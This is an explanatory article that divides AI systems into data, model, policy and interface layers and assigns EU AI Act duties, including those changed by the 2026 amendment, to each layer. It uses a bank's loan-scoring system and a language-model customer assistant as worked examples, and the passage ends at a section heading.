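# Dividing an AI system into data, model, policy and interface layers to find who owes which regulatory duty

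## What are the data, model, policy and interface layers?

Layered decomposition divides an artificial intelligence (AI) system into four functional parts: data, model, policy and interface. It is meant to help lawyers and engineers work out which legal duties apply to each part and who must meet them. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act attach duties to whole systems and to the organisations that supply or use them, whereas engineers build, test and replace individual parts. The layers are an analytical tool that no statute prescribes, and an analyst can separate them even where the software combines them.

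A bank's loan system contains all four layers. The data are records of past loans: what each borrower earned and owed, and whether they repaid. Engineers use these records to train a model, adjusting its numerical parameters until its predictions fit the known outcomes. When a new applicant fills in the form, the model uses the answers to estimate the probability that this person will default, say 12%. The policy is a separate rule, here a cut-off: if the bank lends only below 10%, the system refuses the applicant. The interface, here a screen, shows the refusal to a clerk, who passes it on to the applicant.

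### The four layers in two systems

The data layer is the data that engineers use to train, validate and test the model, plus the data that the system receives or retrieves in use. The AI Act defines each of these uses separately, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. Training data serve to fit the parameters that the system learns. Validation data serve to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings that it does not learn. Testing data provide an independent check before release, and input data are what the system processes to produce an output. A ten-year-old loan record and a form that a customer filled in this morning both belong to the data layer, but the record may reflect the prejudices of earlier loan officers, while the form may just contain a typing error.

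The model layer is the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. In a simple scoring model, the architecture is a formula that adds up an applicant's weighted characteristics and converts the sum into a probability. The weights are the parameters. This definition follows *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which proposes it for neural networks and defines a system as a model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which described a model only by its relation to a system.

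The policy layer is the rules and settings that turn model outputs into actions. The most obvious is the cut-off, but a bank will usually have others, such as a rule that sends borderline cases to an experienced underwriter, or one that refuses applicants under 18 whatever their score.

The interface layer is where people or other systems give inputs, see outputs, and oversee or stop the system. It includes the clerk's screen and the application form, but the answers on the form are data. What the screen shows matters because the clerk may know little else about the system. In its framework for classifying AI systems, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2022) uses credit scoring as a worked example and classes the bank employee as an "amateur", meaning a user without training. The word "refused" alone gives such a clerk less to question than a display with the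 12%, the 10% cut-off and the main reasons for the score.

A system built on a language model, a neural network that predicts text, has the same layers with different contents. The table compares the loan system with an assistant that answers questions from a bank's customers.

| Layer | Loan system | Assistant built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past loan records; the applicant's answers | Training text and sample conversations; customers' messages; documents that the system retrieves while answering |
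| Model | The scoring formula and its weights | The network's architecture and its parameters, often many billions |
| Policy | Cut-off; referral rule; fixed exclusions | System prompt; sampling settings; content filters; limits on which tools the assistant may use; rule for handing over to a person |
| Interface | Application form; clerk's screen; button for requesting a review | Chat window; connections to other software; requests for approval; stop button |

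The policy layer includes system prompts and sampling settings. A system prompt is a standing instruction, such as "do not give investment advice", that the operator places ahead of every conversation. It reaches the model as text, just as a customer's message does, but it counts as policy because the operator writes it to govern what the system does. Sampling settings affect how each fragment of text is chosen. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next fragment, and a sampling rule picks one, so even a single word of the assistant's reply comes from a prediction followed by a decision rule.

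### Why the decision rule has a layer of its own

The same score can lead to opposite outcomes, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the bank gains an amount G when a borrower repays and loses an amount L when a borrower defaults. If the probability of default is p, the expected gain from making the loan is

(1 − p) × G − p × L,

which is positive only when p is below G / (G + L). Let a repaid loan earn €600 and a default cost €5,400. The break-even point is 600 / 6,000, or 10%, and the bank refuses the applicant with a score of 12%. Now let the bank raise its charges, so that a repaid loan earns €900 and a default costs €5,100. The break-even point moves to 15% and the same applicant gets the loan. The records and the parameters are exactly what they were.

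The two parts are also open to different kinds of criticism. A prediction can be checked against what happens. If the scores are accurate, about 88 of 100 applicants who each score 12% would repay and 12 would default. Lending to all of them loses the bank about €12,000 under the original charges and earns it about €18,000 under the higher ones. A 10% cut-off turns away the 88 who would have repaid in order to avoid the 12 who would not. Better data might make the 12% more accurate, but they cannot determine how many sound borrowers a bank ought to refuse for each default it avoids. Somebody has to make that choice and be responsible for it, and that may well be someone other than the person who trained the model. An employee of the bank can change a cut-off in a settings file in a minute, while the model may have come from an outside supplier.

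The distinction also applies beyond credit. In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, Tomić and Štimac (2025) describe a radiology tool that outputs the probability of a medical condition. A threshold determines whether the tool flags an area of the scan. They argue that regulators should look for bias in the decision stage as well as in the forecast.

The policy layer also sets how much the system may do without a person. The OECD distinguishes four arrangements. In the bank example, the clerk may use the recommendation or ignore it, the system may act only if the clerk agrees, it may act unless the clerk objects, or it may act with no clerk involved. The interface layer has to make the chosen arrangement possible, because clerks who have been given a veto can't use it if their screen has no way to enter one.

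In the four-layer scheme, "policy" covers only the rules and settings that people or software apply to the model's output. The word has two other common meanings in discussions of AI. One is a company's written policy, a document approved by managers that might read "we do not lend where the risk of default exceeds 10%". The cut-off in the software is supposed to implement that document, but it is separate, and the two can stop matching if someone changes the settings without updating the document. The other meaning comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, where a policy is a mapping from the situation a system is in to the action it takes. Training produces this mapping, and because it consists of trained parameters, it belongs to the model layer. Engineers who fine-tune language models with this method often call the language model itself "the policy".

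### Risk classes and legal roles

The AI Act is usually described as risk-based regulation. Tomić and Štimac explain that in classical risk-based regulation, regulators direct their resources to the activities where harm is most likely and most severe. The Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But the EU's legislators did much of the sorting by risk in advance, by listing uses, and Tomić and Štimac think it debatable whether the result fits the classical notion.

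Commentators generally count four risk classes under the EU AI Act. The EU prohibits some practices outright, such as social scoring by governments. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for two further prohibitions. High-risk systems are subject to the Act's main requirements because of a listed use or their role in a regulated product. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are subject to lighter duties, chiefly to let people know that they are dealing with AI. Minimal-risk systems are subject to few rules beyond the general law. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which developers can build into many systems.

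*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* notes that credit scoring of individuals is high-risk, so the loan system falls under the Act's main requirements, but these do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a 16-month postponement for listed uses of this kind, which moves the date to December 2027.

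The risk class depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the legal term for the use for which the provider designs and documents the system, including the context and conditions of use. Predicting when a laundry's washing machines will break down would not make a formula of the same type high-risk, and inspecting the parameters alone would not reveal the difference in purpose. Under Article 3 of the Act, the evidence for the intended purpose is in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. The intended purpose is a fact about the whole system and is not contained in any of the four layers.

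Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal non-professional activity. If a software company sells the loan system under its own brand, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the system and uses it under its own name, the bank is both. The Act has no article on a policy layer or an interface layer, so assigning a particular duty to either is an interpretation of the text.

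### Where the division comes from

The practice of dividing an AI system into functional parts goes back at least to the "agent" in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. The agent function links the two by mathematically mapping everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and the agent program is the software that implements it. Sun and colleagues traced most of the current official definitions of AI systems to this book and to the OECD documents that adapted it.

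The OECD published its expert group's version, which has three elements, in *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* in 2019. Sensors collect raw data, operational logic interprets the data for a given objective and produces a recommendation, prediction or decision, and actuators change the environment based on that output. Sensors and actuators can be people, a point the OECD repeats in *How artificial intelligence works*. In the loan case, the actuator is the bank's staff, who approve or deny the loan. According to Sun and colleagues, a strict reading leads to the odd result that a program that only computes credit scores is not an AI system unless the people who act on the scores are counted as part of it.

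In the 2019 account, "model" meant something narrower than "operational logic". The model represented the environment, such as how borrowers behave, while the operational logic was the whole route from input to output. A cut-off could therefore be part of the logic without being part of the model. This distinction became harder to draw in 2022, when the OECD classified systems along five dimensions: People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output. To keep the scheme simple, the OECD combined perceiving with data and input, and outcomes with acting. Sun and colleagues find a third, unannounced merger in the new diagram, where the label "AI model" replaces "operational logic". They are right about the diagram, but the accompanying text is less clear because it still separates the model from the process of using it to generate outputs.

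The loan system's cut-off therefore doesn't clearly belong to one category. It could go under AI Model, as part of how the system reaches an output, or under Task & Output, which covers the resulting action and how much of it is automatic. Sun and colleagues give a similar example from online recommendations, where the model estimates what a user would like and business rules, such as paid promotions, then determine how the system applies those estimates. A policy layer gives such rules their own category, restoring a distinction that the 2019 vocabulary allowed.

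With accountability in mind, the OECD linked each dimension to the people typically responsible for it, such as data collectors for Data & Input and system integrators for Task & Output, but it was not trying to allocate legal duties. OECD (2024) deliberately left liability aside in a later memorandum on its revised definition of an AI system.

No single source defines the four layers used here. The closest published scheme, by Tomić and Štimac, has three components (decision model, data and interface) and places the decision rule inside the decision model. A bank that moves its cut-off from 10% to 15% therefore changes the decision model in their scheme, but in the four-layer division it changes the policy layer and not the model.

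## Which duties in the EU AI Act fall on which layer?

Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so an analyst has to classify a system before assigning duties to its layers. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, such as grading students or scoring borrowers. Both depend on the intended purpose of the whole system.

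### Why classification comes first

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) treat a lending system that scores individuals as high-risk, but not one that assesses companies from their balance sheets. The draft also places a check on an owner who backs a company's loan outside the credit-scoring entry, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. An analyst who found an owner's personal finances in the data layer would still need to know the system's purpose to classify it.

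Human involvement does not change this. A high-risk system must have human oversight anyway, and under the draft a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a clerk who approves each output. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with listed uses, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. But it does not exempt systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal aspects such as economic situation, as the loan system does for every applicant.

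The draft also covers systems made of several components. Suppose a vendor sold the loan system as three products: a formula that outputs probabilities, a rules engine that applies cut-offs, and a screen for clerks. The vendor might argue that the formula decides nothing, the rules engine only compares two numbers and the screen only displays text. This argument would probably fail, because the Commission would classify components as a single system where they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual. A component that could claim the exemption alone loses it if the whole configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The same applies to agentic systems, whose AI components coordinate and carry out linked actions. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, the lawyer Wesley Horion reads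 the passage as preventing providers from using "artificial segmentation" to get around the rules.

The draft leaves the exemption open to procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A program that sorts closed loan files into folders would presumably qualify. One that reads an applicant's income off a payslip is a harder case. The task is clerical, but the income goes straight into the score, so under the draft's wording the program probably counts as part of the high-risk system.

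If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost any context and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes that use.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. Under the draft, components count as one system only for classification, so an analyst can still ask afterwards which component each duty concerns.

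### The articles and their layers

Articles 8 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, but they often don't specify who must act. For example, the system "shall" be accurate and the data sets "shall" be relevant. Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for meeting all of these requirements. Article 26 lists separate duties for deployers.

The table follows the consolidated text of the Act, which includes the 2026 amendments. Eduverse, a website on education law, reproduces this text in several parts, including *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* and *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The layer column is an interpretation, and a lawyer could reasonably dispute several of its entries.

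| Article | Duty | Layer | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(1)–(4) | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data sets; manage their origin, preparation and gaps; look for bias and reduce it | Data | Provider |
| 4a | No duty: a conditional permission to process sensitive personal data in order to find and correct bias | Data | Open to providers and deployers |
| 26(4) | Ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls them | Data | Deployer |
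| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; declare accuracy | Mainly model | Provider |
| 53 | Document the model; inform those who build on it; adopt a copyright policy; summarise the training content | Model, partly data | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| 55 | Evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Model | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
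| 13 | Make the output interpretable for deployers; supply instructions for use | Interface | Provider |
| 14 | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Interface, partly policy | Provider |
| 26(2) | Assign oversight to competent people with authority and support | Interface | Deployer |
| 26(11) | Tell people that a high-risk Annex III system helps to make decisions about them | Interface | Deployer |
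| 50(1)–(2) | Let people know that they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic content | Interface, partly policy | Provider |
| 50(3)–(4) | Disclose emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and certain published texts | Interface | Deployer |
| 86 | Explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Policy, indirectly | Deployer |
| 9 | Run a risk management system | Whole system | Provider |
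| 11 and Annex IV | Draw up technical documentation, including design choices | Whole system, including policy | Provider |
| 12, 19 and 26(6) | Build in automatic logging; keep the logs | Whole system | Provider builds; both keep the logs they control |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | None: concerns the organisation | Provider |
| 27 | Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Whole system in its setting | Certain deployers |
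| 43 | Put the system through a conformity assessment | Whole system | Provider |
| 72 and 26(5) | Monitor the system in use | Whole system | Provider and deployer |
| 73 and 26(5) | Report serious incidents | Whole system | Provider and deployer |

### Data before release and in use

Article 10 corresponds more closely to a single layer, the data layer, than any other article does. It covers the data sets that a provider uses for training, validation and testing, and requires them to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. Whether a data set meets these requirements depends on the system's intended purpose and setting. Ten years of loan records for salaried city workers might suit a bank in that city but not a lender to seasonal farm workers. If engineers write a system's rules by hand instead of training a model, Article 10(6)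 limits the data requirements to the testing sets.

Article 10(2) adds rules on how the provider manages the data. Among other things, the provider has to consider what the data are supposed to measure. For example, one lender may record a default after a single missed payment and another after three months of arrears, and a model will learn to predict whichever event the records contain.

The provider must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. Under the article, this duty applies especially where outputs influence later inputs, as in lending. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its next training set records repayment only for people whom the previous system or earlier loan officers accepted.

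To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a provider may need data on ethnicity, which EU law specially protects, along with data on health and religion. Article 4a permits the use of such data under six conditions, reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. These include that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the job, and that the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The amendment moved this permission out of Article 10(5) and extended it to deployers and to the providers of other systems and models. Article 4a(2) does not oblige these newly included organisations to look for bias, though Article 10 obliges providers of high-risk systems to do so.

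Article 26(4) makes the deployer responsible for ensuring that the data a system receives in use is relevant and representative, to the extent that the deployer controls that data. Article 10 does not cover it. A bank controls much of this data because it designs its own application form and can require recent payslips. The "representative" standard makes more sense for a stream of forms than for one person's form, for example when a bank starts sending student applications to a model that its supplier built for salaried borrowers.

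Documents a system retrieves while answering probably count as input data too, because the Act's definition includes data that a system acquires directly and bases its output on. If a high-risk system draws on a collection that the deployer maintains, Article 26(4) applies. If the provider maintains the collection, neither Article 26(4) nor Article 10 clearly applies, and an authority would have to rely on the more general requirements for risk management and accuracy.

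### Accuracy and the model

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. This duty covers the accuracy of the whole system, so it cannot be assigned to the model layer alone. The model's parameters do most to determine how good the predictions are, but the system's accuracy can change while the model stays the same.

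Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The model gives 700 of them a 5% probability of default, 200 a 12% probability, and 100 a 30% probability, and in each group the share who would default matches the score. A decision counts as correct if the bank lends to someone who repays or refuses someone who would have defaulted.

| Cut-off | Loans made | Repaid | Defaulted | Refused applicants who would have defaulted | Correct decisions |
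|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 665 | 35 | 54 of 300 | 719 (71.9%) |
| 15% | 900 | 841 | 59 | 30 of 100 | 871 (87.1%) |

Raising the cut-off improves this measure by 15 percentage points without changing the parameters. It also lets 24 more defaults through, so whether the system is "more accurate" in a useful sense depends on the metric. If a provider declares 87%, that figure applies to the model with a specific cut-off. It no longer describes the bank's system if the bank moves the cut-off.

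The rest of Article 15 is also hard to assign to the model layer alone. Its list of attacks includes tampering with training data, which affects the data layer, and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which arrive through the interface. A provider may also be able to meet the article's cybersecurity requirements through another law. Under the new Article 42(3), systems that fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, and meet its conditions for high-risk AI count as compliant with those requirements.

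The duties on general-purpose models fit the model layer better, because the law regulates the model directly. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the provider must document how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and must give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* also lists a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Both concern the data layer, although the model's provider is responsible for them.

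Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, broadly those with the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The language model underneath the bank's customer assistant may well fall under these articles, whether or not the assistant is high-risk. The loan formula doesn't fall under them, because it performs a single task.

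### Information and control at the interface

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer, in this case the bank, can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data. Much of the information the provider gives the bank at the interface is therefore about the data and the model.

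Article 14 requires the provider to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank clerk can therefore overrule the system only if the software company has made that possible and the bank has given the clerk the authority to do it.

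The loan applicant, who may never see the system, gets less information. Article 26(11) requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

According to Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, the duties in Article 50 apply regardless of risk class, so they cover the customer assistant. Its provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* divides the remaining duties between providers and deployers. Providers mark AI-generated content so that others can detect it. Deployers label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest, and give notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

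A notice in a chat window clearly belongs to the interface layer. Marking generated text may belong to the policy layer, because some methods hide a statistical pattern in the choice of words by changing the sampling rule, which is in that layer.

### How the law reaches the policy layer

No article of the EU AI Act deals specifically with the policy layer, but the Act still covers cut-offs, referral rules, system prompts and filters, mainly through four provisions.

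The broadest duty is in Article 9, which requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A rule that sends borderline loan applicants to an underwriter is one such control. A cut-off for approving loans can also be a source of risk, for example if it excludes one group of sound borrowers far more often than another.

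The "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9(8) are pass marks for tests, not cut-offs. For example, a provider might decide in advance that the system must catch at least 60% of future defaulters, and then test whether it does so at the chosen cut-off.

Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risks and level of autonomy, which affects how far the system may go before a person steps in. Article 14(5) also sets a specific decision rule. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Although the rule appears in an article on human oversight, it belongs to the policy layer because it determines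 when an output may lead to action.

A third route is the technical documentation, in which Annex IV requires the provider to record the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and the trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements. If the provider ships the loan system with a 10% cut-off, this documentation should include the reasoning about gains and losses behind that figure.

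The fourth is the right to explanation in Article 86, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* describes as a right to explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. The deployer must explain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank tells a refused applicant only that the model estimated a 12% risk, it leaves out its rule of refusing anyone above 10%. Article 86 does not mention cut-offs, but it is hard to see how the bank could explain the main elements of this decision without giving at least the substance of that rule.

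*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) comes closest to listing policy-layer measures, in connection with a new prohibition on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibition covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant technical modification, if the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards. Data cleaning belongs to the data layer, and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests, belongs to the model layer. Most of the remaining technical measures belong to the policy layer: safe prompt design, output controls, guardrails that check prompts as they arrive, and content filters. A recital explains a law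 but does not create duties. Even so, the prohibition could apply to one system and not to another with the same image model, because only the second has effective filters.

Articles 9 and 11 bind the provider, but in practice the bank may choose the cut-off, which leaves a weak spot. The bank must follow the instructions for use, so a provider can limit the choice by specifying a permitted range. If the instructions leave the cut-off open, no article requires the bank to document its reasons as Annex IV requires of a provider. That leaves the bank's duties to monitor the system, assess its impact on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions. Tomić and Štimac's point about bias in the decision stage matters most here, because the bias examination in Article 10 covers data sets and not the rule that a bank applies afterwards.

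### Duties of the whole system

Four separate risk files, one per layer, would not on their own satisfy the risk management duty in Article 9, because the provider must consider how the measures for different requirements interact and judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk. For example, lowering the cut-off reduces losses from default but may send the underwriters so many more cases that they stop reading them properly. The team that maintains the cut-off and the team that designs the underwriters' screen might both miss this.

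The quality management duty in Article 17 applies to the provider as an organisation. It covers the provider's written procedures for design, testing, data management and dealing with authorities, and who is responsible for them. The same procedures may apply to several products.

A conformity assessment demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For AI in Annex I products, it is part of the assessment that the product law already requires. A component's test report can support the assessment, but the provider declares compliance for the system as a whole.

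The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 covers more than the AI system itself. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out before they first use most Annex III systems, and so must deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Our bank must therefore do one even if it is entirely private. It has to describe the process in which it will use the system, how often and for how long it will use it, who is likely to be affected and how, and how it will organise oversight. It must also describe what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain, and complaint handling is not part of any software layer.

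After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review experience from the system's use, and Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider. A bank that follows the internal governance rules of financial services law counts as meeting the monitoring duty. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 governs the provider's reports.

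According to the definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a serious incident includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Suppose the bank discovers that the system has been unlawfully refusing members of one ethnic group. The cause might be old loan records, the cut-off, or a screen that discourages clerks from overriding refusals. Knowing which layer is at fault matters for the repair, but the bank cannot wait to find out before it reports the incident.

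### The 2026 amendment and its dates

Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The original date for Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, and some papers from 2026 wrongly treat the duties as having applied since then. Eduverse warns that commentary based on the earlier timetable is out of date.

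The duties were delayed mainly because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others for high-risk systems were still in development. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to its own confirmation that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this and fixed the dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing.

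White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the postponement is limited to Chapter III, which contains the main high-risk rules. The timetable therefore differs between the layers:

- **General-purpose models:** Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025.
- **Disclosure at the interface:** Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission had explained its scope two weeks earlier in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content.
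- **Permission to use sensitive data against bias:** Article 4a is in Chapter I, which already applies. Recital 9 of the amending regulation says that this is meant to let providers start checking for bias before the duty to do so begins.

The postponement does not literally cover the duties on monitoring, incidents and explanations in Articles 72, 73 and 86, which are in a later chapter. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Article 6 rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. The more natural reading is that the duties have no practical effect until those rules apply.

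The amendment also changed which products the table covers. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act, including Articles 8 to 15, does not apply directly. For products still in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission may limit individual requirements where the product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

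Which authority supervises an AI system can now depend on who built the underlying model. If the same company or group of companies develops both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over that system. Exceptions include regulated products and some systems that financial institutions provide. If a software company builds an assistant on another company's model, national authorities normally supervise the assistant.

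For systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, Article 111(2) says the Act covers operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The draft classification guidelines still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the amended article ties it to the new dates. A bank that installs its loan system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could stay outside the high-risk regime indefinitely. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

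## Where does one layer end and the next begin?

A duty can apply to the model layer only if lawyers and engineers agree on what counts as the model. The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", and Sun and colleagues note that the Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers don't define it either. A company that writes a system prompt for another firm's language model therefore can't look up whether it has modified the model or built something around it.

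Sun and colleagues count an element as part of the model if it is a component of the AI system and consists of trained parameters. The architecture also counts, because parameters are only a list of numbers until something specifies how to combine them with an input. Prompts, settings and stored documents are outside the model.

### Where the test comes from

The test is a simplified reading of the OECD's 2024 memorandum. It describes a model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences, with parameters that change during development and usually stay fixed after release. Sun and colleagues first turned this description into three criteria. They found it unclear whether a filter was "core", and their final version drops that word and requires only that something be a component and consist of trained parameters.

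They define a network's architecture as its exact specification, including the operations it performs, their order and their connections. "Transformer", the name of the design family behind most language models, is too broad to identify a particular model. They count several trained parts as one model if the parts work together to produce a single inference and cannot produce it separately. A mixture-of-experts network, which sends each fragment of text to a few of its many sub-networks, is therefore one model.

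The test is defined only for neural networks, but it carries over easily to the bank's scoring formula, whose weights also come from fitting past data. It does not fit a scorecard that a credit officer wrote by hand, which has no trained parameters and so, under the test, no model. An analyst would have to treat the whole scorecard as policy or widen the definition of a model.

The test is a proposal by Sun and colleagues, not a finding of their literature review. For the academic part of that review, they searched three databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They included 37 of the 896 records they screened. The review is good evidence that usage varies, but it can't show that their line is the right one, and they concede that readers could call it arbitrary. They also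 didn't check whether lawyers and engineers applying the test independently would agree.

### Sorting the elements

Sun and colleagues distinguish only between the model and the wider system, so their test does not assign a layer to the elements that fail it. The table's middle column shows the result of applying the test to each element of the bank's customer assistant. The right-hand column assigns each element to one of the four layers, which is a matter of interpretation.

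| Element | Part of the model under the test? | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Model |
| Architecture | Yes, as an exact specification | Model |
| LoRA adapter | Yes | Model |
| System prompt | No: it is text | Policy |
| Customer's message | No: it is input | Data |
| Retrieval database | No: it holds documents | Data |
| Temperature | No: it is a setting | Policy |
| Filter with a fixed list of words | No: it has no trained parameters | Policy |
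| Trained filter | In some cases | A second model, plus a policy rule |
| Activations | No: they are temporary results of a calculation | None |
| Training data | Not a component, but within the model's "scope" | Data |

Temperature shows how a setting can change the output while the model stays the same. The network gives each possible next fragment of text a raw score. The system then converts the scores into probabilities, in proportion to

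e^(score / T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two fragments are possible and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the system picks the higher-scoring fragment 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The scores and the parameters behind them are identical in both cases.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to specialise a large model. The engineer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers, the adapter, which the system adds to them. For a square grid of weights with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter consists of two thin grids whose product has the same shape as the original:

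W′ = W + B × A.

A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains 65,536 numbers, against nearly 17 million in the matrix itself. The adapter can't answer a question without the original weights, so it belongs to the same model. A bank that trains an adapter on its own customer conversations has therefore changed the model layer, even though the supplier's original file is untouched. Whether this makes the bank the provider of a new model is a separate legal question, for which the European Commission compares the compute used for the change with a threshold of one third of the original training compute.

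System prompts are simpler, although Sun and colleagues classify them inconsistently. In their discussion, they allow that a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, but in their tables they class it as an input rather than a component. Either way, it is outside the model. But a supplier that treats the prompt as temporary input, like a customer's question, might wrongly leave it out of the system's description.

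Retrieval needs to be divided more finely than it is in the table. Sun and colleagues hold that a component that merely retrieves data is not an AI model, which is right for keyword search. But many retrieval systems use a small neural network to find passages with a similar meaning, and by the same test this network is a model. The documents are still data, and the setting that limits the assistant to, say, the five best matches is policy.

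### Filters, learned rules and training data

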